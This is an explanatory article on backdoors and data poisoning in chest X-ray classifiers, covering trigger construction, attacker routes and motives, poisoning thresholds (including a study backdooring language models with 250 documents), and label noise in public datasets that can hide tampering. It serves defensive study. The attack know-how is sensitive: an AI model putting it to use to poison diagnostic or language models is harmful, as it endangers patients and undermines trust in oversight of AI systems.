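# Detecting backdoors in medical image classifiers: chest X-ray datasets and poisoned training data

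## What is a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier?

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest radiograph and returns a score for one or more findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lung. Current classifiers are neural networks, whose rules for recognising disease come from training on many thousands of labelled radiographs. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. A backdoored classifier handles ordinary radiographs about as well as a sound one, but when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns an answer the attacker chose. That answer, called the target label, may be a disease the patient does not have or the absence of one the patient does have. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan.

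### From a radiograph to a list of scores

A network receives a radiograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network now common in chest X-ray research, for everyday photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and maps where each filter's pattern occurs. Early filters tend to respond to edges and later ones to larger structures. DenseNet groups its layers into blocks, and each layer receives the maps of all earlier layers in its block, whereas in an older design it would receive only the most recent ones. Between blocks, the network halves the height and width of the maps, until they measure 7 × 7. It then averages each map to a single value, leaving 1,024 numbers to represent the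 radiograph. The numbers that represent an image at a given layer are called its activations, and several backdoor detection methods analyze them.

The final layer turns the 1,024 activations into one raw score, z, for each label, and a function then converts these scores into probabilities. Softmax, with pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ, makes the probabilities add up to 1, which suits a choice of one class among several. The sigmoid function, with pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−zᵢ), calculates each label's probability separately. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for an effusion (fluid around the lung), 2 for an enlarged heart and −1 for a pneumothorax (air around the lung). Softmax gives 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so two equally clear findings both fall below one half. Sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.88 and 0.27. Because a patient can have both an effusion and an enlarged heart, a multi-label classifier, which gives a separate yes-or-no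 score for each finding, uses the sigmoid. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) adapted DenseNet-121 in this way, replacing its last layer first with a single sigmoid output for pneumonia and then with 14 outputs, one for each finding in the public dataset ChestX-ray14.

Training adjusts the weights so that the classifier's scores better match the labels. For each finding in each image, the loss is −log p if the label marks the finding as present and −log(1 − p) if it marks it as absent, where p is the classifier's score for that finding. A pneumonia score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if pneumonia is labeled present and 2.30 if it is labeled absent. The training procedure adds up the losses over all findings and images, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this many times.

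During training, a classifier can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not that feature is evidence of disease. A chest drain predicts the label "pneumothorax" because doctors insert drains to treat that condition, so a network may rely on the drain and neglect the lung. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A backdoor trigger is in effect a shortcut that an attacker created, and this similarity limits what any detector can do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites a proof, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender assumes something about the attack.

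### How a backdoor gets in

The standard construction comes from *BadNets* (August 2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in networks that classify handwritten digits and street signs. They copied a share of the training images, added a small trigger to each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted the network to output, and trained on the originals and copies together. For the digits, the trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. For the signs, it was an image about the size of a Post-it note, and the resulting networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs.

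Gu and colleagues also looked inside the networks. In one digit network, some first-layer filters appeared to be dedicated to recognising the trigger. In the street-sign network, groups of neurons in the later layers became active only when the trigger was present. The same set of weights handled both normal classification and the backdoor, but the backdoor left traces that a defender can search for.

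Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, carried the construction over to chest radiographs and wrote the insertion of a trigger as

x′ = x(1 − m) + r·m

where x is the clean image, r is the pattern, and m is a mask with the value 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Here is the formula on a grid of nine pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and a trigger of two white pixels:

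```
   image x         mask m       pattern r        result x′
  90 120 110       0 0 0         0   0   0      90 120 110
 100 140 130       0 0 0         0   0   0     100 140 130
  80 115 125       0 1 1         0 255 255      80 255 255
```

For the bottom right pixel, the sum is 125 × (1 − 1) + 255 × 1 = 255, so the pattern replaces the original pixel. For the top left pixel, it is 90 × (1 − 0) + 0 × 0 = 90, so the pixel is unchanged. If the mask takes values between 0 and 1, the same formula describes a blended trigger. With m = 0.1, the bottom right pixel would change only from 125 to 138, and a pattern this faint can cover the whole image without being noticeable.

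A poisoned image is a training example whose pixels, label or both have been altered by an attacker. In altered-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger and replaces the true label with the target label, as Gu and colleagues did. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the pixels and the label remains plausible, so a radiologist who rechecks the labels finds nothing wrong. According to NIST, this usually takes more poisoned images. In label-only poisoning, the subject of *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker changes only the labels, so the hidden rule has to rely on something already in the images, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light appearing together in a street scene.

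### Why an ordinary test does not reveal it

A careful buyer tests a classifier on images not used in training and accepts it only if its performance meets some minimum. A backdoored classifier passes this test because the images don't contain the trigger, so the hidden rule never applies. In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, the backdoored networks with a single target label had error rates on clean digits at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on unpoisoned data, and in some cases slightly lower. On digits with the trigger, the same networks gave the attacker's target label more than 99.9% of the time.

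Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, put the attacker's aim into one expression. The attacker tries to minimise

R_s + λ₁R_b + λ₂R_p

where R_s is the error rate on clean images, R_b is the rate at which triggered images fail to get the attacker's answer, and R_p is the rate at which a person or a program could spot the poisoned images. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ express how much the attacker cares about each. Ordinary validation estimates R_s, which the attacker is trying to keep low as well, and it yields no information about R_b.

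Holding back part of the same dataset for testing does not help detect a backdoor if the dataset itself contains poisoned images with altered labels. Some of those images will land in the test portion with the attacker's labels, and the evaluation will count the attacker's answer as correct. However, errors on clean images went up as Gu and colleagues raised the proportion of images with the trigger, so an attack that poisons too many images may be noticeable in the ordinary test results.

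### Attacks that resemble backdoors

An adversarial example is an image that someone alters after training so that an honestly trained model misclassifies it. NIST classifies adversarial examples as evasion, which happens when a model is in use, and backdoors as poisoning, which happens during training. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". To make an adversarial example, an attacker usually has to query the model many times and compute an alteration that fits it. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger in advance and, in the standard construction, can put the same one on any image. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats this reusability as the key difference between the two attacks.

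Adversarial examples and backdoors are not perfectly distinct, since researchers have also computed single adversarial alterations that work on many images. But Li and colleagues trace adversarial examples to differences between how models and people behave, and backdoors to networks' capacity to learn more than their task requires. They also report an experimental finding that training a model to withstand adversarial examples may make it more vulnerable to backdoors, so a defence against one cannot replace a defence against the other.

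Other poisoning attacks use no trigger. Availability poisoning degrades overall performance until the model is useless, and NIST considers it usually detectable from standard performance figures, which do not reveal a backdoor. Targeted poisoning makes a model fail on a few images that the attacker chose beforehand and does not need to modify later.

### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

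The usual measures are the imbalance ratio, the poisoning rate and contamination. In an invented example, a training set holds 1,000 radiographs, 800 labeled "no pneumonia" and 200 labeled "pneumonia". The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, here 800 / 200, or 4. An attacker who wants pneumonia to go unreported puts a trigger on 50 of the pneumonia images and changes their label to "no pneumonia". The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, here 50 / 1,000, or 5%. Contamination is the poisoned share of the images with a given label. The label "no pneumonia" now has 850 images, so its contamination is 50 / 850, or 5.9%.

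After training, a tester puts the trigger on 100 new radiographs, 20 of which show pneumonia. The classifier labels 15 of those 20 "no pneumonia", so the attack success rate (ASR) is 15 / 20, or 75%. The other 80 images do not count toward the ASR because "no pneumonia" is the correct label for them.

Published definitions of ASR differ on whether to count images that already belong to the target class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, excludes them. Nwadike and colleagues also count only images where the target finding is truly absent, and they require the model's score to reach a minimum confidence. Abbasi and colleagues include all test images. If the classifier reads the 80 healthy radiographs correctly, their formula gives 95 / 100 in the example, and it would give 80% for a trigger that had no effect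 on a classifier that made no mistakes. When most patients lack the disease, a high ASR means little unless the reader knows which images were counted. Even when target-class images are excluded, the ASR should be compared with the result for an unpoisoned model, as Tamang does, because that model will also miss some pneumonias.

Suppose a detector examines the 1,000 training images and flags 60 of them, 40 poisoned and 20 clean. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned images that it flags, 40 / 50, or 80%. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags, 20 / 950, or 2.1%. Even with this low FPR, a third of the flagged images are clean.

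Both rates depend on the defender's threshold for suspicion, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If a detector gives two poisoned images suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean images scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the poisoned image scores higher in five of the six possible poisoned-clean pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

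AUROC also describes how well a classifier recognises disease, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) measured an average AUROC of about 0.81 for DenseNet-121 across the 14 findings of ChestX-ray14. They measured 0.828 for a medical foundation model, which is a large model pretrained on medical images and then adapted to particular tasks. DenseNet-121 is therefore still a reasonable baseline but no longer the best available chest X-ray classifier.

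### Where a defender can look

Li and colleagues compare a backdoor to a lock and the trigger to its key. An attack needs a backdoor in the model, a trigger in the image, and a match between them. A defender can look for evidence in the training set, the trained model and the incoming image. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects 20 attacks and 32 defences for comparison under common conditions. It sorts defences by stage in much the same way, but also includes methods that train safely on suspect data or repair a backdoored model.

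A detector can search the training set for poisoned images by looking for images that produce different activations in the model than other images with the same label. This requires access to the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished product seldom has. It also fails if the attacker changes the model's weights directly instead of poisoning the images.

A defender who has only the finished model can examine only its weights and outputs. One way to detect a backdoor is to search for a small pattern that makes the model give images of every kind the same label, since a backdoor makes this unusually easy for the attacker's target label. Such methods often need a clean set, a small collection of images and labels that the defender trusts.

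The last opportunity to detect a backdoor is when the classifier scores a patient's radiograph. A detector at this stage can alter the image in various ways and check whether the scores change as they would for an ordinary radiograph. It has to decide quickly, and each false alarm affects a real patient's examination.

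## Who could poison a diagnostic model, and why would they?

A backdoor attacker needs access during training, to plant the hidden rule, and again when the model classifies a patient's radiograph, because that image must contain the trigger. Training and classification may happen years apart and in different institutions, so access to training data does not by itself make someone a plausible attacker.

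### Routes into the model

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, consider insiders the most feasible attackers. They drew on 41 security studies and constructed eight hypothetical attack scenarios. Their insider is someone like a radiology technician, data analyst or research coordinator, who contributes data as part of the job. This person knows roughly what kind of model will be trained on the data but cannot access its code, the training computers or the software that reads patients' images. In the scenario about a pneumonia classifier, the insider uses the hospital's image archive to slip 250 to 300 poisoned images into a training set of a million. The retrained classifier then misses pneumonia in certain demographic groups. Belonging to one of these groups acts as the trigger, so nobody has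 to alter a patient's image before the classifier reads it.

Nwadike and colleagues assume a similar insider, who doesn't need to know how long training will last or how the developer will preprocess the images. But their trigger is a patch of pixels, so someone also has to add it to each radiograph before classification.

An insider may be able to change images or labels but not both. A technician might have access to image files but not to the labels, if these come from radiologists' reports. A data analyst might be able to change only the labels. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do with labels alone. They trained DenseNet-121 on a public collection of 26,684 chest radiographs after changing "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" in one group of patients, defined by age, sex or both. In different runs they changed between 5% and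 100% of the group's pneumonia labels. As this share rose, the classifier missed more pneumonias in the targeted group, while its overall performance remained stable. The attacks also affected similar patients, such as those aged 40 to 60 when the target was people aged 60 to 80. The effect also appeared on two other public datasets, except when the targeted patients were children, whom those datasets lacked.

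This attack, which Kulkarni and colleagues call undetectable, is hidden only from a tester who looks just at overall figures. They measured the damage by comparing miss rates between groups on correctly labeled test images, and anyone who knows the patients' ages and sexes could do the same. A pixel trigger is harder to find this way because the tester does not know which pattern to look for.

An outsider could instead publish an altered copy of a public dataset. This person would control every image and label in the copy, but not who downloads it or what other data they add. To trigger the backdoor when the classifier reads an X-ray, the outsider would need someone at whichever hospital ended up using it, or would have to choose a trigger that occurs there anyway. Abtahi and colleagues mention dataset vendors as a weak point, but none of their eight scenarios involves this kind of attack.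 It also looks like the easiest kind to prevent, since a developer can compare the copy with the original file by file.

In federated training, each hospital trains a shared model on its own images and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which combines them into the next version. A malicious hospital controls its own images, its labels and the changes it sends. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 250 poisoned images among 20,000 from one of 50 hospitals. If every hospital contributes the same number of images, the poisoned ones are about 1.25% of that hospital's data but only 0.025% of the total. The other participants cannot inspect them, because federated training is meant to keep each hospital's images private. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (2023) mentions statistical tests that can spot unusual updates, but Abtahi and colleagues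 say an attacker can keep an update within the normal range.

The malicious hospital can add triggers to its own patients' radiographs but not to those taken elsewhere. It would need accomplices to affect other hospitals, or a trigger that appears in their images without anyone adding it. *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) raises the possibility that artefacts from image acquisition, accidental or deliberate, could act as triggers.

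The supplier of a pretrained model has the most control over training. Gu and colleagues assume this attacker can choose the data and the training settings, or even set weights by hand. The customer then retrains part of the model on clean data. To test whether a backdoor survives this step, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new classifier was right on 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a classifier derived from a model without a backdoor, the trigger changed accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. The backdoor therefore survived in a weaker form that caused errors but did not force one particular answer.

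Abtahi and colleagues imagine a poisoned commercial model reaching 50 to 200 institutions, and *BAPLe++* (2026) describes an attacker who distributes small backdoored components for medical foundation models through public repositories. A supplier that reaches many hospitals still needs a trigger at each one, but it normally has no access to patients' images there.

### Motives and harms

Nwadike and colleagues discuss money as the motive. They cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3 to 15% of the $3.3 trillion the United States spends on healthcare each year, or roughly $100 billion to $500 billion. The estimate indicates the size of the incentive, but it covers all healthcare fraud and is not evidence that anyone has manipulated a classifier.

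Attackers with different financial motives would choose different target labels. A practitioner whose payment depends on the diagnosis gains from false findings, while an insurer that uses a classifier to check claims would gain from missed findings. Nwadike and colleagues also mention companies that want approval for a drug or device. Such a company might want more findings if its application depends on how common a disease is, or fewer if it has to show that treated patients recovered.

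Abtahi and colleagues add motives less related to billing. An attacker might want to harm a particular group of patients, sabotage an institution or make a rival health system look bad. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* likewise describes a malicious participant who deceives hospitals as well as insurers.

A false finding exposes a patient to unnecessary tests and treatment. A false report of a pneumothorax, for example, could at worst lead to a chest drain the patient doesn't need. A missed finding delays treatment, which may do more harm than extra tests. Which error is more likely to be noticed depends on how the hospital uses the classifier. If a radiologist confirms every positive result, a false finding gets a second look almost at once. If the hospital uses the classifier to clear normal radiographs, nobody checks the radiograph with the missed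 finding. If it uses the scores to decide which radiographs to read first, a radiologist reads that radiograph late. Abtahi and colleagues point out that if the misses fall mainly on one demographic group, staff may mistake them for a familiar health disparity and not investigate.

### Would a few hundred poisoned images be enough?

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model regardless of the size of its training set, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. If they are right, a larger dataset doesn't protect the model by diluting the poison, and a single insider could insert enough images over a few weeks. They attribute this to training making several passes over the data. With 250 poisoned samples, three to five passes expose the model to the trigger 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean samples there are. Clean samples also help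 the attacker because they don't contain the trigger and so never directly contradict the hidden rule.

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planting a backdoor that makes them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers adapted an existing chatbot model using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. In another experiment, further training on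 clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Three of the five works that Abtahi and colleagues cite for the range of 100 to 500 are about language models. For convolutional networks, they say that about 200 to 400 poisoned images are needed whether the training set has 10,000 images or a million, and they cite a later version of Gu and colleagues' BadNets work. The 2017 version does not support this. It used handwritten digits and 8,612 traffic-sign images for training, and it reports success with 10% of the digits poisoned, or thousands of images. It does not compare small and large training sets. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, Abtahi and colleagues cite a 2018 paper, published two years before that type of classifier was introduced.

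They also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), in which Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues did study image classifiers. When they kept the poisoning rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set, attack success rates varied with no consistent trend. A percentage alone is therefore a poor description of an attack, but this result doesn't show that a fixed number of images always works.

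*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) provides better evidence about images. Carlini and Terzis trained models to match photographs with captions and placed a small patch on some of the photographs. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor's strength stayed about the same as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million images. With 75, it was steady up to a million images and then declined. A network with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did. These results suggest that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned images, which depends on the model and rises somewhat for very large datasets. But these models learned from captions, and the minimum may differ for a classifier that learns from a fixed list of findings.

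Tamang and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) report experiments on image classifiers with a visible patch and altered labels. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two clean-label backdoors, which leave the labels unchanged. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small everyday photographs.

| Experiment | Attack | Poisoned images | Training set | Success rate |
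|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamang, chest radiographs | Patch, altered labels | about 47 | 4,708 | 98.9% |
| Tamang, CIFAR-10 | Patch, altered labels | 500 | 50,000 | 91.7% |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, CIFAR-10 | Patch on images selected to help the attack | 50 | 50,000 | 91.8% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Two clean-label methods | 500 | 50,000 | 1.0% and 2.7% |
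| Schwarzschild and colleagues, TinyImageNet | Two clean-label methods | 250 | 100,000 | 0% for both |

An attacker who controls both pixels and labels can evidently succeed with fewer images than Abtahi and colleagues suggest, at least in training sets of this size. The clean-label attacks failed with numbers of images well inside the range Abtahi and colleagues give. The same two methods had reached 86% and 69% when Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the conditions of the original experiments. Those conditions made the attacks easier, because they allowed larger changes to the pixels and, for one of the methods, used an older network that few developers would choose. A technician who cannot influence labels therefore faces a much harder task than an analyst who can edit whole records.

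Tamang's chest X-ray result is the most relevant to radiology, but it comes from images of only 28 × 28 pixels, on which the 3 × 3 trigger covers more than 1% of the area. His two experiments use datasets that differ in subject as well as size, so comparing them does not test the effect of dataset size. The general claim that a low poisoning rate does not guarantee safety seems well supported. The specific claim that 250 images would backdoor a classifier trained on a million radiographs is an extrapolation, mostly from language models and models trained on captioned photographs.

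### Why not simply alter the image or the report?

Someone who can put a trigger on a patient's radiograph could presumably alter the radiograph in other ways, or change the report, without the trouble of poisoning a model. I therefore think an insider who wants to change a few results at one hospital has no reason to poison one.

 Editing a report takes no knowledge of machine learning, works immediately and does not depend on when a developer next retrains the classifier.

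One poisoned model can serve many hospitals, while an altered report affects one patient. This scale is the usual explanation for why someone would choose a backdoor, but the advantage is smaller with a pixel trigger because someone still has to mark every image. Marking an image is easier than faking a convincing pneumonia. Nwadike and colleagues' triggers were black squares of at most 4 × 4 pixels, and they worked on any patient. The attacker avoids work for each patient only when the trigger is already there, as with a demographic group or a common artefact. An attacker can also add a trigger without access to any computer. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and their backdoored network identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

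A backdoor may also be easier to hide than an altered report, which contradicts the image and may leave an entry in an access log. A backdoored classifier's wrong answer looks like an ordinary software error. But the radiograph still shows the patient's true anatomy, so a radiologist who examines it can correct the mistake, whereas a skilfully altered image would mislead the radiologist too. A backdoor is therefore most useful to an attacker where people act on the classifier's output without looking closely at the image, as an insurer might when checking large numbers of claims.

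Using a backdoor often also makes it harder to hide. When Nwadike and colleagues tested their backdoored classifier, its best AUROC fell from 0.852 when 0.1% of the test images had the trigger to 0.761 at 10% and 0.662 at 50%. A hospital that regularly compared the classifier's output with reliable diagnoses could notice a decline of that size, but it would probably miss an attacker who used the trigger on one patient in a thousand.

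### How long would an attack go unnoticed, and has one happened?

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and possibly years where data are spread across institutions or privacy rules limit comparisons between patients. These figures are expert judgement, and nobody has measured them. The team rates its confidence in five of the eight scenarios, including the pneumonia scenario, as "medium", meaning that the support comes from similar studies in related fields. It rates the other three "low" and none "high".

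They cite a formula for kidney function as an example of how long a systematic error can last. The formula included a patient's race and for decades delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation. This shows that biased results can persist in routine care, but it is weaker evidence of how long a hidden attack would last, because the race adjustment was an open part of the formula.

Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are projections, not documented incidents. Neither they nor the experimental studies described above report a backdoor in a diagnostic model in clinical use. As a precedent, Abtahi and colleagues cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a vendor's software before it went out to thousands of organisations, but that attack did not involve a poisoned model. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because a hospital that does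 not test for backdoors would probably attribute any errors a backdoor caused to ordinary model failure. It also means there is no data for estimating how likely an attack is.

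## Which public chest X-ray datasets are used, and how far can they be trusted?

No backdoor has been documented in clinical use, so researchers plant their own to study, usually in public collections of chest radiographs. Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, *CheXpert*, 2019). Hospitals also keep a written report with each examination, and software can turn reports into labels far more cheaply than radiologists can reread images. Wang, Peng and colleagues used this method to label the 108,948 radiographs they released with *ChestX-ray8* (2017), when the largest public collection had 7,470. They soon expanded the set to 112,120 images and 14 findings and renamed it ChestX-ray14.

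DenseNet-121 became a shared baseline model. CheXNet used it, and Irvin and colleagues then got their best results from it after trying four network designs on their own dataset. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) still used it as the main example. Someone who plants a backdoor in a DenseNet-121 model can therefore compare its performance on clean images with many published results.

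Public data are a less reliable guide to commercial products. In *Copycats*, a study of how medical datasets spread online, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) say that clinical systems are unlikely to rely on open datasets alone. Experiments on public images can show how poisoning affects a classifier, but they reveal little about the quality of a vendor's private data.

### The main datasets

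| Dataset | Size | Source of labels | Form | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | Software reading reports from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Multi-label, 14 findings | Open, with attribution |
| CheXpert | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Software reading Stanford Hospital reports; radiologists for validation and test images | Multi-label, 14 categories | Non-commercial research |
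| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 images, 227,827 reports | Two programs reading reports from a Boston hospital | Multi-label, 14 categories | Signed agreement; training course for the original files |
| PadChest | More than 160,000 images | Physicians for some reports, software for the rest | Multi-label | Research only, no redistribution |
| RSNA pneumonia set | 26,684 labeled images | Radiologists reading the images | Single-label, with boxes around suspect areas | Open download |
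| COVIDx | Varies by version | The collections it combines | Single-label | Depends on the source collection |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 4,708 training images | Physicians | Single-label | Open download |

The MIMIC-CXR figures come from *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024), which describes the version of the dataset that most image researchers use. The PadChest figure is for a 2026 benchmark drawn from PadChest and described in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026).

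These collections share images. The RSNA images come from the NIH collection, and COVIDx includes RSNA images, so a poisoned NIH image could end up in all three. A developer who trains a model on one collection and tests it on another may be testing it on images it was trained on.

The terms of use affect what researchers can publish. Google Cloud, which hosts a copy of the NIH images, lists no restrictions beyond attribution. Under BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement*, users may not share copies or make derivative works other than models. A team that poisons PadChest for an experiment can therefore publish its code but not its poisoned images, and anyone testing a detector on the same attack has to recreate them.

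### How common is each finding?

Wang and colleagues give these counts for ChestX-ray14. An image with several findings appears in several rows.

| Label | Images | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No findings | 60,412 | 53.9% |
| Infiltration | 19,871 | 17.7% |
| Effusion | 13,307 | 11.9% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 11,535 | 10.3% |
| Nodule | 6,323 | 5.6% |
| Mass | 5,746 | 5.1% |
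| Pneumothorax | 5,298 | 4.7% |
| Consolidation | 4,667 | 4.2% |
| Pleural thickening | 3,385 | 3.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 2,772 | 2.5% |
| Emphysema | 2,516 | 2.2% |
| Edema | 2,303 | 2.1% |
| Fibrosis | 1,686 | 1.5% |
| Pneumonia | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Hernia | 227 | 0.2% |

There are 60,412 images labeled "no findings" and 227 labeled hernia, a ratio of about 266 to 1. The 51,708 images with at least one finding have 80,989 positive labels, an average of 1.6 each. "No findings" means the software detected none of the 14 listed conditions, so it does not guarantee a healthy chest.

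The label counts depend heavily on the text-mining software. When Wang and colleagues expanded the labels from eight findings to 14, they also updated this software, and the number of images labeled with atelectasis rose from 5,789 to 11,535, although the collection grew by only 3%. Counts in circulating copies of the dataset also differ slightly from the published ones. One copy lists 1,431 pneumonia images instead of 1,353.

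### How software turns a report into labels

A labeler has to find each mention of a disease and decide whether the radiologist was reporting it, ruling it out or unsure. Wang and colleagues used two existing tools to find disease terms and wrote rules to discard the negated and uncertain ones. Their rules use the grammar of each sentence. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple text pattern may apply "clear of" only to the first condition and record the other two as present.

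Irvin and colleagues kept uncertain mentions of a finding as a separate label. Their labeler searches reports for phrases that Stanford radiologists helped to compile, then checks each mention for uncertainty, negation, and uncertainty again. It checks for uncertainty first because a negation rule would wrongly mark a phrase such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative because of the word "exclude". If a report mentions a finding more than once, a positive mention outranks an uncertain one, and an uncertain mention outranks a negative one. The labeler marks each finding as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it.

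The "uncertain" label covers both a radiologist's doubt and vague wording such as "heart size is stable". It is often more common than the positive label. In *Structured dataset documentation*, Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021) count 18,770 CheXpert training images labelled uncertain for pneumonia and 6,039 labelled positive. Another 2,799 are explicitly labelled negative, and the remaining 195,806 are blank.

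Before training, the developer must decide how to handle the uncertain labels. Irvin and colleagues tried ignoring them, counting them all as negative or all as positive, filling them in with a first model's predictions, and treating "uncertain" as a third class. No approach was best for every finding. Counting them as positive instead of negative raised the AUROC for atelectasis from 0.811 to 0.858 but lowered it for consolidation from 0.932 to 0.899. With only 200 validation studies, the confidence intervals overlap.

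Developers may mean different things by "ignoring" an uncertain label. Irvin and colleagues left out only the uncertain label and still trained on the image's other labels, while *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes the method as dropping the whole record.

This choice also changes the measured size of an attack. Suppose an attacker adds 60 poisoned images labeled as pneumonia to CheXpert. Contamination of the pneumonia label is about 1% (60 / 6,099) if the developer counts uncertain labels as negative, but 0.24% (60 / 24,869) if the developer counts them as positive. A published contamination figure for CheXpert is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers handled uncertain labels.

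### How many labels are wrong?

Wang and colleagues had two annotators mark the findings in 900 NIH reports. Across the 14 findings, 94.4% of the software's positive labels were correct, and the software caught 94.4% of the findings the annotators had marked. For pneumonia, the figures were 88.9% and 87.3%. On reports from another public collection, only 44.4% of the positive pneumonia labels were correct, although that collection has few pneumonia cases.

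Irvin and colleagues compared their labeler with the NIH one on 1,000 Stanford reports. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels with the share of findings caught and has a maximum of 1. For recognising an uncertain pneumothorax, the NIH labeler scored 0.167 and theirs scored 0.762. For recognising that a report rules out an enlarged heart, the scores were 0.000 and 0.909. The comparison favours their labeler because they developed its rules on Stanford reports, but it shows how badly a labeler can perform on another hospital's wording.

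Both tests measure how well software reads a report. They cannot reveal an error by the radiologist who wrote it, or a diagnosis based on something other than the image.

Park, Sayres and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Med-PaLM 2 in the refinement of MIMIC-CXR labels*, used a medical language model to reread the MIMIC-CXR reports. They asked three radiologists to settle 1,378 cases in which the model disagreed with the CheXpert labeler. The CheXpert label was right in 19% of these cases and the language model in 66%. Since the sample contains only disputed labels, 19% is not the labeler's overall accuracy. Park and colleagues also report that the CheXpert labeler agreed with a radiologist's labels on a separate set of test reports more than 90% of the time for most findings.

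Radiologists also disagree with each other. Park and colleagues' labels overlap with that separate set in 263 places but match in fewer than half of them. In most mismatches, the radiologist who labeled the separate set had marked the finding as not mentioned. Some of the "errors" in these datasets are therefore differences in labeling rules.

### How honest errors hide altered labels

If the error rate that Wang and colleagues measured holds for all of ChestX-ray14, about 4,500 of its 80,989 positive labels are wrong. An insider who poisoned 250 images, the number Abtahi and colleagues suggest, would add little to that total. The pneumonia figures imply that the software missed roughly 175 cases, so an attacker who changed 50 pneumonia labels to "no findings" would increase the number of missed cases by less than a third.

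Spot checks are unlikely to find these 50 images. A reviewer who rereads 1,000 randomly chosen "no findings" images would find 0.8 of them on average, and has a 44% chance of finding none. Any that turned up would look like other pneumonias the software missed. Blank labels make the tampering even easier to hide. For pneumonia in CheXpert, blanks outnumber explicit negatives by 70 to 1, so an attacker who deletes a positive label leaves a blank, which is the most common entry.

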